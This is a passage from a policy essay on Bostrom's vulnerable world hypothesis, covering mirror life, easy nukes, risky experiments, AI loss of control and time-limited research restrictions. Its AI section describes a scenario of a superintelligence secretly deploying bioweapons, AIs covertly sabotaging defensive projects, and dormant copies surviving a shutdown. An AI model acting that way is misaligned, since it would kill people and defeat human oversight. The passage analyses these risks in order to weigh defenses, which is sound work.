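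Safe indoor space would also be much harder to provide. An empty room is safe in an ordinary pandemic, but with mirror bacteria outside, each home would need filtered air, clean water, sterile surfaces and a way for people to enter without bringing in dust on their clothes. Hospitals can do this for small numbers of patients. David Vetter, a boy born without a working immune system, lived in sterile enclosures for 12 years. The do-it-yourself conversions in Snyder-Beattie's plan are still unproven.

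Food might be the hardest problem. If the bacteria killed crops, survivors would need something like the gas-fed food factories that Richards studied. That plan assumed a healthy workforce, but these builders would be working in respirators and could die from one careless mistake.

People in a few well-supplied refuges might survive, but most people would die, and no defense could restore the lost parts of the living world. Snyder-Beattie himself presents his plan as a backup in case prevention fails.

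Adamala and colleagues recommend a fairly light restriction. Funders would not support attempts to create mirror bacteria, and governments would not permit them. Nobody would be allowed to make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and governments would consider monitoring purchases of certain mirror components. Chemists could still make single mirror molecules for medicine, and most research on synthetic cells could continue. This restriction would probably pass the necessity test, because no milder measure seems likely to work. Relying on containment wouldn't work, since Adamala and colleagues argue that once a deliberately weakened strain existed, someone could remove its safeguards fairly easily.

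Pressure for a binding rule grew in 2026. According to kz24.news, the research organization RAND published a strategy in July to prevent anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that it could be catastrophic. The Economist urged countries to withhold funding, control orders for unusual components and limit AI systems that might help create mirror life. On September 28, specialists met in Singapore to discuss regulation.

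According to the Mint opinion column *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, the voluntary halt has held so far for five reasons: the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous work, the researchers were few enough to coordinate, no state had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to stop. A hundred autonomous communities could not count on all five conditions lasting. One community with a rich patron and a different view of the risk would be enough to end the halt, so the ban should be one of the few rules that bind everyone.

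### Easy nukes

In Bostrom's thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. An attacker could build the bomb inside the target city, so missile defenses would be useless and there would be no warning. Unlike a pathogen, a nuclear explosion also has enough energy to break through a wall.

People would be harder to kill with nuclear bombs if they lived farther apart, but they would have to give up cities. Suppose each bomb destroys 11 square kilometers, about the area that burned in Hiroshima. It could kill 110,000 people in a city with 10,000 per square kilometer, but only 1,100 at a density of 100. Spreading 8 billion people that thinly would take 80 million square kilometers, more than half of Earth's land. Deep shelters would also save lives if people never had to leave them, but living there would mean giving up cities too.

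Prevention would have to stop almost every attempt. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause such destruction whatever the penalty. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide. If each tried to destroy a city and police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed, or eight if police stopped 99.9 per cent. Bostrom expects that governments would ban physics research, confiscate glass and batteries, and perhaps execute people on the spot for having them. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

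So where no defense exists, restriction may fail too. Real nuclear bombs are less frightening because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. That difficulty protects people without anyone having to be watched, so it makes sense to preserve it. Bostrom advises against research on enriching uranium with lasers, because this could produce weapons material with less energy and in smaller plants. The benefit, slightly cheaper nuclear power, would hardly be worth the risk.

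### An experiment with a hidden outcome

In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues on the Manhattan Project calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. In 1954 physicists calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 megatons, or at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. As Bostrom remarks, we were lucky that the mistake was in this calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

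Bostrom's example of a Type 0 vulnerability is a particle accelerator experiment that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" in a self-sustaining reaction that consumes the planet. Physicists have studied this possibility and judged the chance negligible, partly because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and Moon for billions of years at higher energies than any accelerator reaches. Bostrom agrees that the chance is tiny if their analysis is correct, but he is more concerned that it might contain a hidden flaw, as the Castle Bravo calculation did.

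A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a safety study puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the study contains a serious error, and that in this case the real risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is about

1/1,000,000,000 + (1/10,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in 10 million

This is about a hundred times the study's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The numbers are invented, but in general, once a calculated risk is low enough, checking the calculation reduces the real risk more than refining the answer does.

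No defense would help against an experiment like this, because there would be no time to respond and nowhere on Earth to hide. A settlement on Mars might survive the loss of Earth, but it would not survive another disaster physicists have considered, in which empty space decays into a different state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light.

Surveillance wouldn't help either, because nobody would have any reason to stop the experiment. The only useful prevention is careful review beforehand, and autonomous communities are badly placed to provide it separately. Suppose an experiment really is fatal, and each of a hundred communities has its own reviewers, who would each have a 2 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one community goes ahead is

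1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 per cent

A single review that bound all of them would have a 2 per cent chance of the same mistake. In practice the reviewers would read each other's work, so the gap would be smaller. A shared review would still be much safer, and it would only need to cover experiments that create conditions found nowhere in nature, so few communities would notice it.

### AI that escapes human control

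People who otherwise agree on a great deal disagree about the possibility of an AI that no one can stop. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others, has an ending in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in 2030. It secretly infects the world's cities with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and hunts down the survivors with drones.

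Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that this scenario gives one side enormous new powers while leaving everyone else's defenses about where they are today. It argues that if AI has cured cancer by 2029, people should also have much better ways to protect themselves. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with filters, lamps and sensors.

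Buterin roughly estimates that better air might cut disease transmission 4-fold, telling people immediately that they are infected 3-fold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold, or 18-fold altogether. He thinks a 10- to 20-fold cut would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, but this holds only near the top of that range. Measles infects roughly 12 to 18 people per case where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would just about stop it, while a 10-fold cut would not. An AI could also design something more contagious. Buterin admits that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thinks neither could give an AI a sudden and complete victory.

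Buterin hopes that a good chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position from starting such a war, though he doesn't claim that humans would win it easily. Deterrence depends on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security and not answer to the dominant AI. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once. And it must not control public information so completely that people stop trying to defend themselves. Buterin thinks cybersecurity will eventually favor defense, because developers with excellent tools can find the bugs before they release the code. To resist manipulation, he wants people to have their own AI systems that run locally and are loyal to them.

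Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the scenario nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He agrees that a friendly and equally advanced AI could foil any particular attack. But he expects the leading companies to have merged or pulled too far ahead by then, and he thinks even a six-month lead might be decisive. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of one another. Even then, at least one would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making one to take more than three months.

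How much a six-month lead matters depends on the pace of progress. If the relevant ability doubles every four months, the leader is a little under 3 times ahead; if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times ahead. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, was less worried because he thought building factories and taking over the world would both take years, so a defender six months behind might still have time.

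Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, made an objection that seems harder to answer. If the best AIs are all working together against humans, people will be relying on those same AIs to develop the defenses, and the AIs could fail to produce the important ones or produce poor versions. Davidson suggested that human experts could list the 50 most promising defensive projects and compare their list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could fund plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the crucial ones, and that people would never agree on whether this was sabotage or an ordinary difference of opinion.

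Demski also thought that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people can think of. If so, showing that each known method might fail would be only limited reassurance. The argument is hard to test, because the AI could have anticipated any defense that anyone proposes. But it fits what is known about attacks on weak points, since a more capable attacker is better at finding the one route that defenders have missed.

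Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, tries to avoid this problem with defenses that don't depend on outsmarting the AI. He distinguishes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible", and argues that preparation can move some cases from the second group to the first. An AI needs data centers, networks and power, and to operate worldwide without people it would also need robots and factories. If machines require a cryptographic key to act, and people can cut the power with physical switches, the AI faces mathematical and physical limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. It would then have to persuade the people who hold the keys, so Buterin's worry about persuasion still applies.

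Such defenses can do great harm themselves. In the worst cases, Gruetzemacher would accept shutting down power grids and production, although billions of people depend on them. Governments would be more willing to do this if their citizens could get through the shutdown, so stockpiled food and backup power would indirectly help to contain an AI. But a shutdown doesn't remove the danger if dormant copies of the AI survive on scattered devices and restart when the power returns.

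The disagreement depends mostly on whether defenders would have capable AI they could trust. If they would, Buterin's argument is strong. If not, they could still use defenses installed beforehand, such as a filter or manual switch from 2026, which would work without a loyal AI. That is a good reason to build defenses early, but a weak reason to let any community build an AI it might not be able to control. Buterin still wants to slow the development of superintelligent AI, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and to make AI companies more transparent.

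Kokotajlo prefers protecting potential victims to hunting for attackers where both are possible. But he points out that people deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody could make everyone impossible to kill. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the most powerful AIs have to be safe in the first place.

### Do such technologies exist, and would bans stop them?

Critics of the vulnerable world hypothesis question its comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, where nobody knows a ball's color until it comes out. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, considers this picture crude because technology grows out of earlier technology in steps that engineers can explain. No invention has destroyed civilization so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Ćirković replies that luck is notoriously difficult to prove.

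A more hopeful version of the urn contains an antidote for every black ball. On that view, communities should pursue many lines of research at once, so that a danger and its antidote are more likely to arrive together. This helps only slightly. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. Drawing ten balls at a time instead of one lowers the chance that the black ball arrives before its antidote from 50 to 45 per cent. Faster research helps much more if people can survive for a while after the black ball appears. A fatal physics experiment would leave them no such time, and an antidote for mirror bacteria would have to reach every forest and field.

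Restrictions may also bind the wrong people. Companies that want cheaper fuel for power stations would obey a ban on laser enrichment, while a government that wanted a bomb would ignore it. This objection is fair, but a state working in secret, without a commercial industry to learn from, would probably take longer to succeed. Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and that success would itself be a catastrophe because it would leave humanity permanently stagnant. He defends only limits on particularly dangerous lines of work.

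Ćirković fears that surveillance and oppression would create more of the people Bostrom worries about, the "apocalyptic residual". He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity because of what she suffered in China's Cultural Revolution. He would shrink the residual by opposing totalitarianism and helping people leave extremist movements. Bostrom had already estimated that halving the residual would reduce the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number needed to cause a catastrophe lies between the old total and the new one, and we don't know whether a future technology would require one attacker or many thousands.

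Ćirković's other suggestion is to map possible technologies in advance and identify the black balls before anyone develops them. He offers both ideas as additions to Bostrom's policies. Mirror life shows that mapping can work, because researchers recognized the danger at least a decade before anyone could create it, when few people were doing the work and a narrow ban would be a small burden on them. The map would be least useful for an experiment whose danger depends on physics that nobody yet understands.

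## Can defenses arrive in time, and what should hold until they do?

A vulnerability in Bostrom's sense begins when somebody discovers an easy way to do enormous damage. It lasts until protection becomes affordable or people lose the technology needed to do the damage, and if neither happens, it is permanent.

Even if defenses can eventually protect against a danger, they may take years to prepare. In the earlier example, the hundred communities' laboratories together release a dangerous pathogen about once every ten years. Suppose no defense works yet, so every release causes a global catastrophe.

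| Years until defenses work | Risk of catastrophe with no restriction | Risk if a restriction cuts releases tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 5 | 39% | 5% |
| 10 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 86% | 18% |

Having defenses ready after one year instead of ten lowers the risk as much as restricting research tenfold for all ten years, without anyone giving up research. But a restriction can start almost immediately, while nobody can guarantee a working defense by a particular date. The communities might therefore accept a restriction now, provided it ends when the defenses are ready.

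### Getting the protection first

Differential technology development is the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would shorten the time between a danger and the defense against it. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues recommend it to governments and funders in a 2022 paper of that name. If a danger would become feasible in 2035 and the defense in 2045, delaying the danger by three years and speeding up the defense by four would cut the gap from ten years to three.

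Besides defenses, Sandbrink and colleagues want to advance technologies that make dangerous work safer and substitutes that make it unnecessary. For the bird flu laboratory, a safer technology might be a better containment cabinet, and a substitute might be a computer model that predicts which mutations to watch for, so nobody has to breed the strain. Communities have good reason to like substitutes, because researchers still get their answer and the neighbors face no new risk.

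The approach depends on predicting which technologies will matter. The gene-editing tool CRISPR came partly from research on how the bacteria in yogurt fight off viruses, and a funder looking for dangerous biology in 2005 would probably have ignored that research. Some technologies also help both attackers and defenders. An AI that finds software flaws, for example, protects or endangers people depending on which side gets it first.

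Slowing down a discovery is also difficult when many independent researchers could make it. Suppose a hundred laboratories would each take 50 years on average to make a dangerous discovery, with each succeeding at a random time. The first success would come after about six months on average (50 ÷ 100). If half the laboratories agreed to stop, it would come after a year. If 90 stopped, it would come after five years. The few that refuse largely determine how long the delay lasts, which is why Buterin considers slowing technology unstable in a world without totalitarian control. He grants that it has worked for a time in some cases, such as nuclear weapons.

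Speeding up a defense takes much less agreement. If the same hundred laboratories were trying to discover a defense, one success would be enough, because everyone else could copy it. Most of the delay would then come from manufacturing and installing the defense.

### How long is the buffer?

With AI, defenders often get some warning, because a few companies build the most capable models before anyone else can. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls this warning period an adaptation buffer, which she defines as the time from when people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability to when the capability is widely available.

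Building the best AI model costs more each year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government can therefore track who leads in AI by watching a small number of enormous data centers, but to stop beginners from making smallpox, it has to restrict an ability that more people can afford every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

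A simple formula shows how long falling costs would take to end the buffer:

buffer in years = log(cost at first ÷ cost attackers can afford) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

Suppose a capability costs $100 million at first and attackers can afford $100,000. If the cost falls fourfold each year, the buffer before attackers can afford the capability lasts five years. If it falls tenfold, the buffer lasts three. A rule that doubled attackers' costs would add only six months in the slower case and less than four months in the faster one. If someone steals or publishes the finished model, the buffer can end that day.

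Estimates of the real gap depend on what people mean by wide availability. Buterin assumes that a laptop can do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier. Toner writes that a high-end gaming chip can often match a world-class computing cluster within a couple of years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, puts the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. A few months may be enough to patch a well-maintained browser, but it is far too short for Snyder-Beattie's respirator program, which would take more than two years, or for replacing a hospital's old equipment.

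The buffer can also shrink without anyone training a better model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a small model can often match a larger one by using more computing power on each question. In one experiment they cite, combining many attempted answers let a small open model perform about as well as o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. Attackers can also connect a model to better tools, and once someone has worked out how, the instructions spread freely. So a model that seemed safe to release may become dangerous later.

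Toner suggests that companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of new capabilities, for instance by keeping their best models private for a time. They can also forecast dangers earlier by testing how much their models would help someone make a weapon. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help beginners make known pathogens. Hong and colleagues later found no clear benefit to beginners from that year's models, but if her forecast was somewhat early, it gave defenders more time.

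She doesn't claim that adaptation will always work. She is pessimistic about a world where several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. Her argument also excludes AI that escapes human control, because people have long experience of adapting to misused tools but none of adapting to machines smarter than themselves.

### Resilience or nonproliferation?

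Toner was responding to a 2025 strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, guard models against theft and build safeguards against misuse into them. This approach is called nonproliferation, after the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against nonproliferation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think it is almost impossible to enforce, since many organizations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. Enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. They also consider nonproliferation brittle. If everyone depends on keeping a model secret, a single leak defeats the strategy, and if most software uses the same few models, attackers can exploit one flaw everywhere.

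They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, a principle that applies directly to autonomous communities. Since they think experts are unlikely to agree about AI risk, they conclude that policymakers should prefer measures that people with very different views can accept. Early warning systems and accident reporting, for example, would help whether or not AI ever became superintelligent.

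Their 2026 essay adds the precedent of automated tools that found software flaws on a scale no human could match. For years, anyone could download these tools, but defenders used them too, and software became safer. The precedent is encouraging, but those tools mostly reported flaws, whereas the newest AI models can carry out whole attacks on simulated networks.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that ordinary precautions stop ordinary criminals but would fail against a hostile superintelligence. It accepts that controls on AI could buy time while the systems are still close to human ability. It also objects to giving risks low priority just because they are speculative. In early March 2020, some people thought a Covid pandemic was too uncertain to worry about because nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread as easily outside China, and waiting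 for that proof meant preparing too late.

Other critics agree that resilience helps but doubt that it can work alone. Defenders would need an answer to every weapon that a widely available AI could help design, and failing against one might be disastrous. On this view, better defenses raise the level of AI capability that is safe to release but don't remove the limit. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, is also irreversible, because copies can't be recalled. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that policymakers cautiously encourage open models and be ready to change course, but changing course could only stop future releases.

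Both sides would accept a short delay. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that restricting access might help for a while, and Toner favors it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect controls to become less feasible as more developers appear, but they present adaptation as a complement to controls. The two sides disagree about what to do if the delay ends before the defenses are ready. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments would then keep adding restrictions, while their critics fear an irreversible release.

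That could easily happen, because resilience is politically harder than restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor note that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. They argue that this makes restrictions tempting even where resilience would work better. But governments can be slow with restrictions too. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), Shaw, Herzog and Potter warn that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design rules.

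### Buying time

In January 2025 Buterin accepted part of this criticism. People worried about AI had told him that speeding up defenses would be a fine plan if superintelligence were 50 years away, but that superintelligence might arrive in about six years. He called this the most compelling argument against his earlier essay and proposed two ways to slow dangerous AI development.

He would start with liability, so that people who cause harm with AI pay for it. He would hold users responsible first, because they decide what an AI does and liability would make them want systems they can control. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider making the AI's developers or providers liable. His most original suggestion is to include the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would give a power company, for example, a strong reason to secure its computers.

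Liability works best for harms that somebody can afford to pay for. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, whether the disaster costs $10 billion or $10 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to prevent the larger one. Buterin also admits that liability wouldn't restrain militaries, which he thinks are the most likely source of a disaster involving superintelligent AI.

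If the world needed something stronger, he would want the ability to cut worldwide computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years. Each industrial AI chip would contain a component that lets it run only if it receives weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't exempt a favored country or company. Consumer devices would be unaffected.

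How much time a cut in computing power would gain depends on how fast computing power is growing. If it would otherwise triple every year, a tenfold cut would set it back about two years, and a hundredfold cut about four. Buterin thinks a year of urgent preparation could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

The cut would also slow defenders who rely on AI. The scheme allows no exemptions, even for a vaccine laboratory. People could still make respirators, install air filters and apply existing software patches. A pause would therefore help most if communities had a list of such work ready before it began.

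The arrangement would give the bodies that sign a great deal of power. Any one of them could stop the world's large AI systems by refusing to sign, and a small community might have no influence over any of these bodies. Buterin still prefers limits that apply equally to everyone over letting one country gain a decisive lead and impose its terms on the rest.

He calls both liability and the hardware pause "temporary stopgaps". He estimates that laptops would catch up with today's supercomputers in about five years, so the delay helps only if people use it to build defenses.

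### Are we ready?

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, ends its chapter on managing risk by discussing resilience. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that the report treats resilience as an important area for further investigation, and that policymakers are still deciding how to fund resilience measures and judge whether they work. Efforts so far have been uneven and largely untested.

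The report also says that everyone has a reason to leave resilience to someone else. Suppose a $10 million warning system would prevent $50 million of expected harm, spread evenly over a hundred communities. Together they should buy it, but each would gain only $500,000, so none would pay for it alone. RAND offers governments a competitive motive by describing AI risk management as one of five races between countries, since accidents and misuse reduce what a country gains from AI.

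Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure how prepared a country is. They look at three things:

- vulnerability, meaning background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as poor health or heavy reliance on digital services
- coping capacity, or what is available immediately after a shock, such as medical stockpiles and emergency teams
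- adaptive capacity, or longer-term measures that reduce the risk, such as training security specialists and screening DNA orders.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. They found that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of chemical and biological purchases, and its government agencies' cybersecurity. But up-to-date figures were hard to find, and nobody had defined how much resilience would be enough. They could compare Australia with other countries, but that comparison doesn't show whether Australia would survive an attack.

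They suggest that developers could adjust an AI's safeguards to the country where people use it. If a country is well defended against cyberattacks, a model with some hacking ability might need fewer limits there. This makes sense for harm that stays in the country. But someone in a well-defended country could use the model to attack a poorly defended one, so for harm that can cross borders, the safeguards should depend on the least defended potential victim.

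Combining the measurements into a single score could also mislead. Suppose an outbreak response has four steps, all of which must work. Three succeed 99 per cent of the time, and the fourth only 20 per cent. The average success rate is 79 per cent, but the whole response works only 19 per cent of the time. The communities would learn more from a surprise drill than from a single score.

Simons and colleagues adapt the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and try it out on Microsoft's public documents. They warn that "resilience" could become a buzzword that lets companies pass responsibility to the people who have to live with their products. A community with a dangerous laboratory could pass responsibility to its neighbors in the same way by telling them to buy better masks.

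### A restriction that can end

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. In December 2017 it introduced a new procedure for reviewing such research and lifted the pause, without requiring evidence that the country had become better able to withstand a leak.

The communities could instead tie a restriction directly to their defenses. The table shows how this might work for the bird flu research, with invented targets.

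| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Readiness test | In surprise drills, 95 per cent of critical workers in every community receive a working respirator within 24 hours, and laboratories detect a harmless test sample within a week |
| Expiry date | The restriction ends after five years unless the judge finds that the defenses have failed the test |
| Independent judge | A panel that neither the laboratories nor the sellers of defenses appoint or pay |
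| Reinstatement | Laboratories must stop work within 30 days if the defenses fail a later drill |

The test of whether defenses are ready should measure how well they work instead of how much was spent on them. If inspectors check 300 randomly chosen respirators and all of them work, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 are faulty. They should also look for common-mode failures, in which one fault disables several defenses at once, because drills may not reveal them. The standard has to be public from the start, so that opponents of the research can't keep raising it.

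An expiry date forces a decision but doesn't guarantee a careful one. After the September 11 attacks, the US Congress set 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The communities should also decide in advance what happens if the panel can't agree. It seems reasonable to let the restriction lapse if civilization would survive the danger, but the restriction should probably continue if civilization might not survive it.

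The expected number of deaths from lifting a restriction depends heavily on how likely the defenses are to fail. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that they don't work, and that lifting the restriction would raise the yearly chance of a release from 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent. That adds about 0.85 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would kill 15 per cent of humanity, or 1.2 billion people, lifting the restriction would cause about 10 million expected deaths a year, and few lines of research could save that many lives. If the chance that the defenses don't work were only 1 in 1,000, it would cause about 100,000.

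The panel needs technical experts, but people who would bear the risk should also have seats. Gandhi and colleagues want affected communities to help decide which risks matter, since experts can't settle that question with data alone. Choosing some members by lot from communities without laboratories would make the panel harder for interest groups to control.

Reinstatement matters because defenses decay. In 2006 California began building an emergency reserve that included mobile hospitals and about 50 million N95 masks. It cut the funding in 2011 during a budget crisis, nine years before Covid. Population immunity also declines. The United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, so most people alive today have no protection, and an escaped smallpox virus would be much more dangerous now than in 1972.

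The communities can't take back every permission they give. They can close a laboratory, but they can't erase a genetic sequence it has published or a model that people have downloaded. They might therefore allow the experiments once the defenses pass their first test, but require the defenses to work well for several years before letting anyone publish the most dangerous details.

Tying restrictions to defenses also gives a community that dislikes the research a reason to neglect its own defenses, since that could keep the restriction in force. One remedy is for the communities that want the research to pay for the defenses of those that don't. At Snyder-Beattie's target price, respirators for a neighboring town of 50,000 would cost $500,000. This arrangement resembles Nozick's idea of compensating everyone exposed to a risk, except that the neighbors receive protection before anything goes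 wrong. For a virus that could spread worldwide, defenses would cost far more than a single laboratory could afford, so communities with similar laboratories would have to share the cost.

### When the rules are hard to change

People who want few common rules usually want those rules to be hard to amend, so that a temporary majority can't add more. Suppose changing the shared minimal framework requires the consent of 75 of the hundred communities. Any 26 could then keep a ban in place long after defenses had made it unnecessary. If the framework instead guaranteed a right to do the research, any 26 could preserve that right after the defenses had collapsed.

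A restriction can outlast its reason, as US export controls on encryption software did. The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and executive officials eventually relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restriction had been part of a constitution, courts and officials would have had much less power to loosen it.

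The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution. Its general ban is difficult to amend, but its lists of specific chemicals are easier to change. If the treaty's executive council recommends a change, it takes effect unless a member state objects within 90 days. In 2019, after an attack in England with a Novichok nerve agent, the member states agreed to add Novichok agents to the lists.

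The communities could similarly put the readiness test, the panel and the right to appeal in the framework, and leave the particular lines of research to a list that is easier to change. Each entry would need an expiry date to keep the list from growing indefinitely. Permissions could expire too. If a laboratory's license lasted a year and renewal required a recent successful drill, a failure in the neighbors' defenses would stop the research at renewal, without 75 communities having to agree.

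## Would a well-defended world leave communities freer?

Communities that can survive one another's accidents have less reason to inspect each other's laboratories. In his 2025 essay, Buterin argued more broadly that liberal and decentralized orders thrive when defense is easy. When defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all that probably ends with the strongest in charge.

He argues in part that people who are always in danger will, out of fear, accept a protector who may then stay in power permanently.

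Buterin also thinks groups without a central authority are bad at punishing harm. He had advised Gitcoin, a fund that matches small donations to shared software projects. After a quarrel over grants to Twitter influencers, he suggested letting donors pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. His 2023 essay treats this as a small example of how collective attempts to punish harm can turn into mob justice, so even democratic organizations often leave such decisions to a central board. Good defenses reduce the number of these decisions. For example, governments have less need to hunt down every hacker if software is secure.

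One dispute over donations is weak evidence, but the point seems to hold for dangerous research. A hundred communities would probably disagree about which experiments are reckless, and they would need to settle fewer of those disagreements if the experiments couldn't do them much harm.

In *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025), Buterin applies the same hope to self-chosen communities, which he wants to compete without violence. In 2023 he gathered about 200 people in Montenegro for two months to try out such a community. He reports that in later gatherings, interest in new forms of government and in legal autonomy often faded, partly because unhappy members could start a rival event. We can't learn much about defense from these experiments, because each took place in a country that already had an army, police and hospitals.

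### Mountains, seas and castles

Buterin's main historical example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold a great deal of power and voters settle major questions by referendum. He credits its survival to clever politics and to mountains that are hard to invade. But in 1798, despite the mountains, French armies overran the country within months and replaced the old confederation with a centralized republic.

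Mountains also don't make a society free. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) models a contest in which a ruling elite and the rest of society each invest in power. The state becomes despotic if the elite starts far ahead and stays weak if society does. If they start in balance, each pushes the other to grow stronger, producing an inclusive state that ends up more capable than a despotic one. The published version, *Weak, Despotic or Inclusive* (2023), illustrates these outcomes with Prussia, Montenegro and Switzerland. Montenegro is at least as hard to invade as Switzerland, but for centuries it had feuding clans and hardly any state.

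Rough terrain can even do harm. Jimenez-Ayora and Ulubaşoğlu (2013), in *What Underlies Weak States*, argue that it makes cooperation between groups harder, so rugged countries provide too few public goods and suffer more civil violence. This matters for the communities because a shared vaccine factory is a public good. Air filters don't have this drawback, since they stop germs without blocking roads. Buterin thinks that ideally trade would be easy and invasion difficult.

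His other example is Zomia, the uplands of Southeast Asia that James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009). Scott argued that many hill peoples descended from people who had fled the taxes, conscription and slavery of the valley kingdoms. Steep terrain protected them, as did moving often and growing root crops, which they could leave in the ground where soldiers would struggle to seize them. Some hill groups also raided their neighbors and sold captives, so escaping the state did not free everyone.

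Scott thought his account mostly stopped applying after about 1950, when roads, aircraft and telephones let governments reach the hills. Buterin similarly worries that automated surveillance using AI could let dictators watch every village, which they have never had enough attention to do. He told 80,000 Hours that the Russian authorities sometimes let a protest go ahead, identify the participants from camera footage, and visit them at night days or weeks later.

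Buterin also borrows from the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts trading sea powers with conquering land powers. Britain is one of his examples. The sea helped protect liberty at home, but the navy also helped Britain conquer about a quarter of the world's land. A community that is well defended when its neighbors aren't could likewise become more dangerous to them.

Buterin uses the castle as a counterexample, saying he wants defense "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castles were very good defenses, but they also protected lords from their own subjects. After the conquest of 1066, the Normans built hundreds of them to control England, often forcing the people they were subduing to do the work. When cannons later made castles vulnerable, the main beneficiaries were kings who could afford cannons, which fits his claim that easy attack favors the strongest.

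These cases support a narrower claim than his. Easy defense helps a free community survive if its members control the defense themselves, and if their neighbors are defended too. A respirator in each household meets the first condition. A vaccine factory that belongs to one community may be more like a castle, because its owners could refuse to supply anyone who disobeyed them.

### How an active shield would work

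Some defenses require finding an attacker and intervening. The Foresight Institute has developed Drexler's old idea of active shields into a design with many independent operators, which it calls "multipolar". The bird flu laboratory can illustrate how it would work.

1. Monitoring. Sensors on the laboratory's DNA synthesizer record what it makes and encrypt the record. Software then analyzes the data without showing it to anyone. The Foresight Institute compares this to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about a bag. Some facial recognition systems already work on encrypted images and report only whether a suspect appears.
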